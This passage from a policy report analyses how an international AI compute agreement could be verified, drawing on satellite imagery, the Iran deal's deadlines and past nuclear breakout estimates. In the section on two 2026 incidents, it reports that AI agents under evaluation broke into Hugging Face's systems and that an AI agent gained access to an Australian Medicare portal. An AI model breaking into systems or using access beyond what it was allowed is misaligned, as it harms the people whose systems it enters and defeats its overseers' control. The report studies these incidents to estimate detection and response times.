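None of this gives a detection time in days, but the timing rule does imply a minimum monthly chance of detection. In the earlier step-by-step example, a violator with no chips needed 529 days. Analysis and response take 90 of those days, so someone has to notice the violation within the first 439. If the chance of noticing is the same every month, it has to be about 15% to give 90% confidence of detection in time. A violator who had hidden the chips and prepared the site before the agreement began would need only 319 days, which would raise the required chance to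 26% a month. An inspectorate can't tell from the description "unclear effectiveness" whether its informants and shipping records come close to those rates.

### What satellites can see

In *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, the Federation of American Scientists compared satellite images of two large data centres with their owners' announcements. The first was in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Its builder, Khazna, said in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. Khazna first promised to open the site by the third quarter of 2025, and later gave December 2026 as the date for the initial phase.

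Satellite images worked well for checking a claim about a known site, but recognising the site without one would have been much harder. An image from May 2024, five months before Khazna announced the project, shows two fenced construction yards and some temporary storage units, which could have been the start of almost any construction project.

At the second site, Colossus in Memphis, xAI had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines. Photographs from a commissioned flight in spring 2025 showed 35. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra ones, and a satellite image from October shows 12. Outsiders discovered a real violation from the air, but the site was famous and its neighbours were already watching it.

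Estimates of computing power from such images are rough. Analysts counted the cooling equipment at Colossus and estimated that the data center used between 200 and 500 megawatts; the published figure was 300. An inspectorate that knew only this range would be uncertain about the number of chips, and therefore the training time, by a factor of about 2.5.

The Federation of American Scientists concludes that ordinary satellite images are poorly suited to finding unknown data centres or monitoring activity at finished ones. Its study covers sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, so it excludes projects as small as the 10,000-chip one in the earlier example, which would draw only about 15 megawatts. Thermal images might help, since computers give off heat. A commercial satellite launched in March 2026 can distinguish heat sources about 3.5 metres across, but analysts would still have to tell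 data centres from other warm industrial buildings.

### Two incidents in 2026

Recent accidents offer rough evidence of how long detection and response take. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July, nine days after the attack began and four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. OpenAI and two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, published fuller accounts on 26 August, 46 days after the attack began.

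The other case seems to have taken longer to reach a government. An AI agent reportedly gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June, and the Australian government learned of it on 10 September. If those dates are right, the delay was 84 days. In the running example, breakout takes 180 days, and analysis and response leave 90 of those days for noticing a breach. A delay of 84 days would use all but six of them. But the developer may have known much earlier, so the figure is better evidence about reporting than about detection.

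We can infer little from either case about how long it would take to discover a breach that a state is hiding. OpenAI had its own logs and strong reason to find the cause, and Hugging Face had noticed an intruder. A secret training run has no victim to report it, and the people who hold the logs would be the ones concealing it, which suggests that hidden breaches would take longer to discover. But under an agreement, inspectors at declared sites would be looking for breaches from the first day, and might well be faster than companies that weren't expecting one. The two cases also exclude any incidents that nobody has noticed.

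### Deadlines in the Iran deal

The Iran nuclear deal set deadlines for only part of the process of inspecting a suspected site. If the IAEA suspected forbidden work at an undeclared location, it first had to explain its concerns and ask Iran to clarify them, and this stage had no deadline. If the answer didn't satisfy the agency, it could request access, and each step from then on had a time limit. Iran Watch's *How Will Inspections Work in Iran under the Nuclear Deal?* follows the access procedure day by day to its end on day 24. If Iran still refused, the other parties could begin the process of restoring sanctions.

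| Step | Time limit | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Iran and the IAEA try to agree on access or an alternative | 14 days | 14 days |
| The deal's Joint Commission advises what Iran must do | 7 days | 21 days |
| Iran carries it out | 3 days | 24 days |
| The Joint Commission considers a complaint that Iran has not complied | 15 days | 39 days |
| Foreign ministers, an advisory board or both consider it | 15 days | 54 days |
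| The Joint Commission considers the board's opinion | 5 days | 59 days |
| The Security Council votes, or sanctions return | 30 days | 89 days |

The total assumes that each step follows the last without a pause and that nobody agrees to an extension. It happens to match the 90 days in the running example. With a breakout time of one year, it leaves about nine months for someone to become suspicious and for Iran to answer the first questions. By 2023, an American official put Iran's breakout time at about 12 days, and the first step alone could have taken longer than that.

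Two of the voting rules prevented obstruction. The Joint Commission had eight members and needed five votes, so the United States, Britain, France, Germany and the EU could decide without Iran, Russia or China. The Security Council had to vote on keeping the sanctions lifted. If that resolution was vetoed or otherwise failed, the old sanctions came back automatically, so no member could use a veto to block them.

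For AI, 24 days' warning is probably far too long. Uranium can leave traces that inspectors detect long after the equipment has gone, but in 24 days someone could erase the disks in a data centre and remove the chips, leaving the building and its unusually large power supply. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues allows only 24 hours.

### What happened in 2025

The last stage of the procedure ran almost exactly to schedule. Britain, France and Germany notified the Security Council on 28 August 2025. On 19 September, a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted failed (United Nations, *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*). Russia and China then proposed extending the deal's timetable by six months, but the council rejected this on 26 September by nine votes to four (United Nations, *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint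 Comprehensive Plan of Action*, 2025).

The sanctions returned on the night of 27 to 28 September, at the end of the thirtieth day. EEAS's *Iran* (2025), a statement from the EU's diplomatic service, confirmed this on the 28th. The EU amended its own sanctions the next day through the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2025/1972* (2025).

Iran began exceeding the deal's limits in mid-2019, and European governments started the 30-day procedure about six years later. That delay was about 70 times as long as the procedure itself. The American withdrawal in 2018 had complicated matters, and the European governments hoped to negotiate. They acted seven weeks before their power to restore the sanctions was due to expire.

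The response also probably did not stop the breach. At the meeting on 26 September, France complained that Iran would not disclose where it kept 450 kg of enriched uranium. Russia denied that any sanctions had returned, and Iran called the procedure void. The deal had also recorded Iran's warning that it would treat restored sanctions as grounds to stop complying. A vote or a signature doesn't end the response time if the breach continues.

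### Responses that governments could prepare

Halting the violator's chips would be the most direct response to a breach at a declared site, though chips at hidden sites would keep running. A halt would require a switch that the host cannot remove, and an agreement on who may use it and on what evidence. The tamper-resistant processors that Scher and Thiergart describe might serve as the switch once they are ready. Baker and colleagues warn against monitoring devices that double as enforcement tools, and suggest requiring several parties to approve each use. Those parties would have to be reachable at any hour, and the accused country should not have a veto.

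A country could instead restart its own research to offset the violator's gain. To do so quickly, it would have to keep a team together, reserve enough chips, and store the code and the latest models in working order. In Gan's model, each month of delay in restarting ends the agreement about four months sooner, so this preparation could be very valuable. But a country that can restart within a day can also cheat that quickly. The parties would have to let inspectors watch their reserve teams, or accept a slower restart in return for a longer breakout time.

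Sanctions are the easiest response to prepare, because governments can write the laws in advance and agree on what will trigger them. Sanctions could cut off new chips, chip-making equipment and access to foreign data centres. Since few companies make advanced chips, deliveries could stop within days of a decision. But a violator that already has its chips can finish the run without another delivery. Sanctions are therefore mainly useful as a deterrent, or against a project that still has to buy most of its hardware.

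To avoid another six-year wait, governments could copy the automatic return of sanctions in the Iran deal. A response would then begin when inspectors reported a breach, unless the parties voted to stop it. Because of the risk of false alarms, it would be safer to make only steps that do little harm and can be reversed automatic, such as suspending chip deliveries or pausing the suspected jobs for a few days. The parties could use those days to check the evidence before deciding on anything more drastic.

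### Exercises that would measure the delays

Most of these delays could be measured before an agreement depends on them. Baker and colleagues call for pilot programmes with willing companies, and for red teams, which try to defeat a system to find its weaknesses. A red team could start a harmless but unapproved training run in a declared data centre on a date the inspectors don't know. Observers would record when the inspectors first noticed something and when they were sure. Some months should have no breach, to show how often inspectors raise false alarms. A handful of runs would provide little evidence, as with the timed trials of breakout.

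To test how long hidden sites take to find, a government could move a few thousand registered chips to an ordinary warehouse and time another country's analysts as they looked for them. The analysts should have to search a whole region, because knowing where to look is the hard part. A cheaper test would give them satellite images of several hundred industrial buildings and ask which ones contain data centres. A volunteer state could also receive an unexpected request for access, and observers could time how long inspectors took to reach the machines.

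Officials need practice too, so organisers could give ministers' staff ambiguous evidence and time how long they take to agree on a response. The measured time would probably be shorter than in a real crisis, since nobody in an exercise risks a war or a trade dispute. Tests of the equipment are more reliable. Operators could actually halt a group of chips on command, and a reserve research team could try to resume a paused project.

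It would be best to time the whole sequence together at least once. Suppose analysis takes at most 30 days in nine out of ten exercises, and response takes at most 60 days in nine out of ten. If the two are independent, both stay within their limits only 81% of the time. They may not be independent, because confusing evidence is likely to slow the inspectors and then the governments.

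## When the estimate is too uncertain to set a schedule

Nobody can rehearse an entire breakout, although inspectors can rehearse an analysis and governments can rehearse a response, so the breakout time in the timing rule will always be an estimate. For AI, the plausible values differ at least tenfold. Nuclear analysts have made similar estimates since the 1940s, which provides a long record of how wrong such estimates can be and why.

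### The record of nuclear forecasts

Nuclear weapons have mostly spread more slowly than experts expected. Yusuf (2009), in *Predicting Proliferation*, surveyed six decades of forecasts and found them far more pessimistic than events justified, especially those by independent experts. Hymans (2012), in *Botching the Bomb*, reports that most official American and Israeli estimates in the 1990s had Iran acquiring nuclear weapons by 2000. Analysts then moved the date to 2005, to 2010 and, by the time Hymans wrote, to 2015.

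The Soviet Union built an atomic bomb sooner than American intelligence expected. Analysts thought it would most probably have one in mid-1953, and could have one in mid-1950 at the earliest. They repeated this forecast in August 1949, five days before the first Soviet test. A planner who used the earliest date would still have been about ten months late.

Such dates are only a rough test of breakout estimates, because the date of a country's first bomb also depends on when the country starts building one, if it ever does. Crisis Group's *Missing the point on Iran’s nuclear breakout time* (2015) points out that Iran's breakout time had been under six months for four years, yet Iran had not built a weapon. The estimate may have been right all along. *The Perils of Predicting Proliferation* (Montgomery and Sagan, 2009) warns that start and completion dates are often ambiguous even for countries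 that did run weapons programmes.

### Iraq before and after 1991

Iraq is a better case for finding the causes of error, because inspectors searched the country after the Gulf War of 1991 and saw what it had built. Analysts had been wrong mainly because Iraq had hidden sites from them. The WMD Commission's *Case Study*, part of a presidential inquiry into American intelligence, reports that American agencies had detected no coordinated weapons programme, so in November 1990 they judged that Iraq probably wouldn't have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s. The American target list of 16 January 1991 contained two nuclear sites, but inspectors eventually found more than twenty, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Early Western Assessments*.

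Baute (2004), who directed the IAEA's Iraq office, writes in *Timeline Iraq* that Iraq ran most of its hidden activities in undeclared buildings at its Tuwaitha nuclear research centre, rather than in remote places. The programme went undetected for a decade because inspectors checked only what Iraq had declared.

The discoveries shortened the estimates. Davis and Kay (1992), in *Iraq’s Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, concluded that one hidden enrichment plant had put Iraq 18 to 30 months from having enough material for a bomb. Britain's official Iraq Inquiry (2016) reports that after the war, British analysts thought Iraq could have made its first weapon by 1993, two years earlier than they had previously assessed, if the fighting hadn't interrupted the work.

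Hymans thinks the revised estimates were too short. After ten years of work, Iraq had produced no weapons-grade uranium, and he blames the programme's managers. In 1987 the head of the programme, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, asked the leader of the centrifuge team how long the first machine would take. The scientist thought it would take two years but said one because he was afraid, and the head of the programme gave him 45 days. The team rushed, and the rotor cracked on its first test run. Hymans believes a well-motivated, professional team with the same equipment could probably have built a bomb within a couple of years.

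He sees the same pattern elsewhere. All seven countries that started dedicated nuclear weapons projects before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that started later, only three had succeeded by 2012, and those three took about 17 years. Libya bought a full set of equipment on the black market, and inspectors later found much of it still in its packing crates.

Estimates also depended on the assumed route to a weapon. The Wisconsin Project's *Testimony* records that, before the Gulf War, American officials reportedly thought Iraq could make a crude device in six months to a year through a crash programme. Experts had earlier estimated that it would need five to ten years to develop a reliable weapon. American analysts later judged that Iraq could have had a weapon within a year if it obtained the material abroad, but would have needed five to seven years to make the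 material itself, according to *Intelligence Community Analysis of Iraq's Nuclear Program*.

Technical disagreements matter, but they seem to have caused much smaller errors than missing a whole enrichment plant. Cochran cites two American studies of how long a state would need to set up a small, makeshift plant and extract its first plutonium from spent fuel. One estimate was four to six months and the other about eight. For enrichment, Crisis Group notes that experts who start from the same numbers still disagree about how efficient the centrifuges are and how quickly a state could rearrange them.

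After 1991 the main uncertainty was Iraq's intentions. In 1997 American agencies thought that Iraq would need five to seven years to produce enough material for a bomb. That may well have been a reasonable technical estimate, but the agencies couldn't tell whether Iraq had already started. In 2002 most of them concluded that it had started again and would probably have a weapon within the decade. Investigators who searched the country after the 2003 invasion found that it had not tried to build one since 1991.

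### Iran since 2025

Recent estimates for Iran differ partly because they measure different things. *How Close is Iran to a Nuclear Bomb?*, from the Israeli research institute INSS, explains that analysts used to count only the time Iran needed to get enough uranium for a bomb, while some now add the time to build the explosive mechanism. The Jerusalem Post's *Ex-intel, atomic chiefs* reported that estimates from American and Israeli agencies and others at one point ranged from three months to two years.

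The next table combines figures from *Disruption or Dismantlement*, the American think tank CSIS's analysis of the Israeli and American strikes of June 2025, with figures from Ynet's *Despite war, Iran could still build nuclear weapon within a year*.

| Estimate | What it covers | Time |
|---|---|---|
| American, before the strikes (CSIS) | Material for one bomb | 1–2 weeks |
| American, before the strikes (CSIS) | Assembling a deliverable weapon | At least 3 months |
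| Israeli, before the strikes (CSIS) | A crude device | 15 days |
| American, before the strikes (Ynet) | Material and a bomb | 3–6 months |
| After the strikes, if Iran can still reach its enriched uranium (CSIS) | Material for one bomb | 1–3 months |
| After the strikes, if it cannot (CSIS) | Material for one bomb | At least 6–12 months |
| American, after the strikes (Ynet) | Material and a bomb | 9–12 months |

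Even when CSIS counts only the material, its two estimates after the strikes are far apart. They depend mainly on what happened to Iran's most highly enriched uranium. The IAEA has been unable to verify that since inspections stopped, and knowing more about Iran's centrifuges wouldn't settle it.

For AI too, hidden resources seem the most likely source of a large error, since an undeclared copy of a strong model could let a secret project skip most of the work. Poor management might make a secret project slower than its chips would allow, much as it slowed Iraq's bomb program, but an inspectorate shouldn't count on that. Hymans finds that states with professional institutions built their bombs fastest, and a government that took over a leading AI company would start with a team that already worked well.

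### What the range does to the interval

The earlier estimates for a hypothetical violator with 10,000 chips ranged from 29 to 289 days. The next table applies the timing rule to them, again assuming four inspections and 90 days for analysis and response. It illustrates the rule and does not forecast any real breakout.

| Assumption | Breakout time | Detection window | Longest interval |
|---|---|---|---|
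| Algorithms do not improve | 289 days | 199 days | About 50 days |
| Algorithms improve 3-fold a year | 208 days | 118 days | About 30 days |
| Algorithms improve 60-fold a year | 129 days | 39 days | About 10 days |
| The violator starts from a permitted model | 29 days | None | None |

Overestimating breakout time is worse than underestimating it. If inspectors come every 50 days and breakout really takes 129, a violator who starts just after a visit won't be caught in time, because the next visit comes 11 days after the window has closed. If inspectors come every 10 days and breakout takes 289, they make about 36 visits a year when seven would have been enough. The extra visits waste money and disrupt the data centres, but they don't let a breach through.

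### The chance of being too late

An inspectorate can also describe its uncertainty with a probability distribution. A lognormal distribution is a natural choice because errors in a breakout estimate multiply. A violator might have half or twice as many chips as expected and need half or twice as much computation. Under a lognormal distribution, breakout is as likely to take less than half the median time as more than double it.

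As an illustration, suppose the median is 180 days and 90% of the probability lies between 45 and 720 days. A schedule is too late if breakout takes less time than four inspections, analysis and response. The chance of that is

Φ(ln(time needed / 180) / σ), where σ = ln(720 / 180) / 1.645 ≈ 0.84

Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given value, and σ measures how wide the range is. With monthly inspections, the time needed is 4 × 30 + 90 = 210 days, so the chance of being too late is 57%. The last column of the table repeats the calculation for a narrower range with the same median.

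| Schedule | Time needed | Too late, if the range is 45 to 720 days | Too late, if the range is 120 to 270 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly inspections | 210 days | 57% | 73% |
| Weekly inspections | 118 days | 31% | 4% |
| Constant observation that notices a breach at once | 90 days | 21% | Under 1% |
| Weekly inspections, with analysis and response in 30 days | 58 days | 9% | Under 1% |

With the narrow range, moving from monthly to weekly inspections almost solves the problem. With the wide range, weekly inspections still fail nearly a third of the time, and even constant observation fails a fifth of the time, because breakout may be over before governments can respond. In that case, cutting the time for analysis and response from 90 days to 30 helps about twice as much as replacing weekly inspections with constant observation.

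Monthly inspections do worse with the narrow range. They need 210 days, which is longer than the median, so they work only if the median is much too low. A precise estimate makes that unlikely, but the inspectorate can also see from it that weekly visits would be enough.

These percentages are somewhat too pessimistic, because a schedule that doesn't leave time for four inspections may still leave time for one or two. If each inspection has a 50% chance of finding the breach, monthly inspections would catch about 60% of breaches in time with the wide range, and weekly inspections about 74%. With the narrow range, monthly inspections would catch 75% and weekly inspections 98%.

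Estimates of breakout time can be wide even for a programme that inspectors have watched for decades. CSIS's figures for Iran after the strikes run from one month to at least a year, so a range from 45 to 720 days, where the top is 16 times the bottom, is not unreasonable. Real uncertainty may be greater than experts' estimates suggest, since the Soviet test came before the earliest date that American analysts thought possible.

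### When an estimate cannot guide the schedule

No inspection schedule is safe if the low end of the breakout estimate is shorter than the time needed for analysis and response. In the wide example, the low end is 45 days and the delays take 90. More frequent visits would still raise the chance of catching a slower breakout in time, but no frequency would be enough for the fastest ones in the range. The Israeli estimate of 15 days for a crude Iranian device has the same problem, because analysis and almost any diplomatic response would together take longer.

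Another warning sign is that plausible values imply very different inspection intervals, though this matters only if inspectors can't visit often enough to meet the shortest one. The narrow range of 120 to 270 days implies intervals of anywhere from 7.5 to 45 days. An inspectorate that can visit weekly can do so and ignore the disagreement, but one that can visit only monthly should look for another remedy.

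An estimate may also become outdated before the inspectorate can revise it. Less than six months after Israel's prime minister warned that Iran might have a bomb as early as 2013, Israeli officials were giving a date of 2015 or 2016, as Hymans noted. In AI, estimates are more likely to get shorter. If the computation needed fell threefold each year and breakout depended on computation alone, the safe interval in the 180-day example would halve in about three months. The parties can build a steady decline like this into the schedule in advance, but a leaked model or a sudden improvement in methods is harder to plan for.

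Breakout time may depend on something inspectors can't see, such as whether a violator has kept a copy of a deleted model. An average is then useless for setting a schedule. Suppose breakout takes 29 days if the copy exists and 289 if it doesn't, and the two are equally likely. The average of 159 days implies a visit every 17 days. Visits at that interval do nothing against a violator who has the copy, and are about three times as frequent as necessary against one who doesn't. The inspectorate would do better to spend the money for these visits on finding out whether the copy exists.

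### Choosing a schedule anyway

An inspectorate whose estimate fails these tests still has to decide when to send people. One method is to compare expected costs:

yearly cost = cost of inspections + chance of a breach × chance of being too late × harm

Suppose, for illustration, that a visit costs $1 million, the chance of an attempted breakout is 2% a year, and a successful one does $100 billion of harm. With the wide range, moving from monthly to weekly visits costs an extra $40 million a year and prevents about $530 million in expected harm. Once visits are weekly, cutting the time for analysis and response to 30 days would prevent about $440 million more, while constant observation would prevent about $200 million more. The parties should therefore speed up analysis and response first, unless that costs more than twice as much as constant observation.

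The method makes the assumptions visible, but nobody knows the chance of a breach or the harm it would do. It also treats the chance of a breach as fixed, although more frequent inspections might deter some violators. And if the possible harm is human extinction, the formula justifies almost any expense.

A simpler method, which avoids putting a value on harm, is to plan for a low percentile of the estimate, such as a breakout time that the inspectorate thinks has only a 10% chance of being too long. In the narrow example, the tenth percentile is 131 days, which implies a visit about every 10 days. In the wide example it is 61 days, so no schedule works until analysis and response take less than 61 days. Weekly visits would be enough only if analysis and response took no more than 33 days.

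The objection to worst-case planning is that it can justify any burden, because planners can always choose a lower percentile. In the wide example, the fifth percentile is 45 days and the first is 25, and the method has no rule for where to stop. People who already want to shut a programme down can keep choosing more alarming assumptions until the numbers support a shutdown.

Iraq is an example of this danger. The Iraq Inquiry quotes an earlier British review, led by Lord Butler, which found signs that intelligence officials had estimated Iraq's capabilities on an "over-cautious or worst case basis" without always saying so. Baute writes that between 1998 and 2002, when no inspectors were in the country, people took the most pessimistic readings of vague intelligence at face value.

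The WMD Commission found that American intelligence analysts had begun to demand proof that Iraq did not have forbidden weapons, and that some treated contrary evidence as a sign of concealment. Iraq said it wanted certain aluminium tubes for rockets, and the tubes had the same dimensions as those in rockets it had previously declared. Most agencies still concluded that the tubes were for centrifuges and described the rockets as a cover story.

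A very short breakout estimate can also be dangerous for the country it describes. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability* (2026) argues that Iran's ability to build a bomb quickly invited attack rather than deterring it. A government that believed a rival could build a dangerous AI within weeks might also attack, even if the rival had no plans to build one.

Cautious planning is still reasonable, since the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb nearly four years earlier than the central US estimate. But the parties should choose which percentile of the breakout estimate to use before they know what schedule it will produce, and publish the median next to it. They should also agree on the maximum number of inspections a site must accept, and on what evidence would lengthen the estimate. Unless they agree on that evidence, a country that cooperates fully may never be able to qualify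 for fewer inspections.

### Comparing the remedies

When the low end of the range of breakout times is shorter than the time needed for analysis and response, lower ceilings can help as much as a faster response. In the wide example with weekly inspections, lowering the ceilings enough to double every plausible breakout time would cut the chance of being too late from 31% to 9%, the same as cutting analysis and response to 30 days. Doing both would cut it to about 2%. Lower ceilings don't rely on politicians acting quickly, but they prevent more uses of AI than a faster response does, and they do little against a violator who has kept a stronger model.

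Crisis Group argued in 2015 that the United States could launch air strikes on Iran within days, so there was little practical difference between 6, 12 and 24 months of breakout time. This is plausible for a known site under close watch, but Crisis Group thought Iran was more likely to use a secret site, where most of the breakout time might pass before anyone noticed.

A fast response may also only delay a violator. Before the American strikes in June 2025, the United States estimated that Iran would need three to six months to build a bomb. The strikes lengthened that estimate to between nine months and a year. Two more months of war in 2026 didn't change it, partly because most of the targets were conventional. The parties to an AI agreement would similarly have to consider both how soon a response would come and how long it would delay the violator.

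Random visits help when the inspectorate doesn't know how long the window is. If the window is only 20 days, random visits that come once a month on average, each with a 50% chance of finding a breach, still have about a 28% chance of catching the breach in time. They don't help if there is no window at all, so they don't replace a faster response.

Triggers are useful when the estimate may change suddenly. The parties could agree to extra inspections, or a temporarily lower ceiling, whenever someone leaks a strong model, publishes a much more efficient training method or fails to account for a batch of chips. Losing the ability to check something important should also be a trigger, as it should have been when inspectors could no longer verify Iran's enriched uranium. But a trigger works only if someone notices the event, so it offers little protection against secret improvements.

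Continuous monitoring removes the wait between visits and can also improve the estimate of breakout time. Baute reports that the IAEA sent inspectors to Iraq on limited missions for three years after the Gulf War. In August 1994 it established a permanent presence in Baghdad and could inspect any place at any time without notice, which he considers far more effective. However, those inspectors had access to the whole country, not only to declared sites.

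Better measurement is the most attractive remedy when plausible breakout times imply very different schedules, but it doesn't reduce the danger by itself. If a trial narrows the range from 45–720 days to 120–270, the chance that weekly visits will be too late falls from 31% to 4%. But the trial might instead show that breakout takes about 60 days, and then weekly visits will almost always be too late. Averaged over all possible results, the chance of being too late remains 31% unless the parties change something in response. The benefit is knowing whether they need to lower the ceiling.

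The last inspections in Iraq show both the value and the limits of measurement. Inspectors returned in November 2002, after almost four years in which satellite images and defectors' stories had failed to settle what Iraq was doing. Within three months, the IAEA had addressed most of the concerns governments had raised about nuclear work. On 7 March 2003, its director general told the Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme and needed more time to finish. They had to leave later that month, before the invasion.
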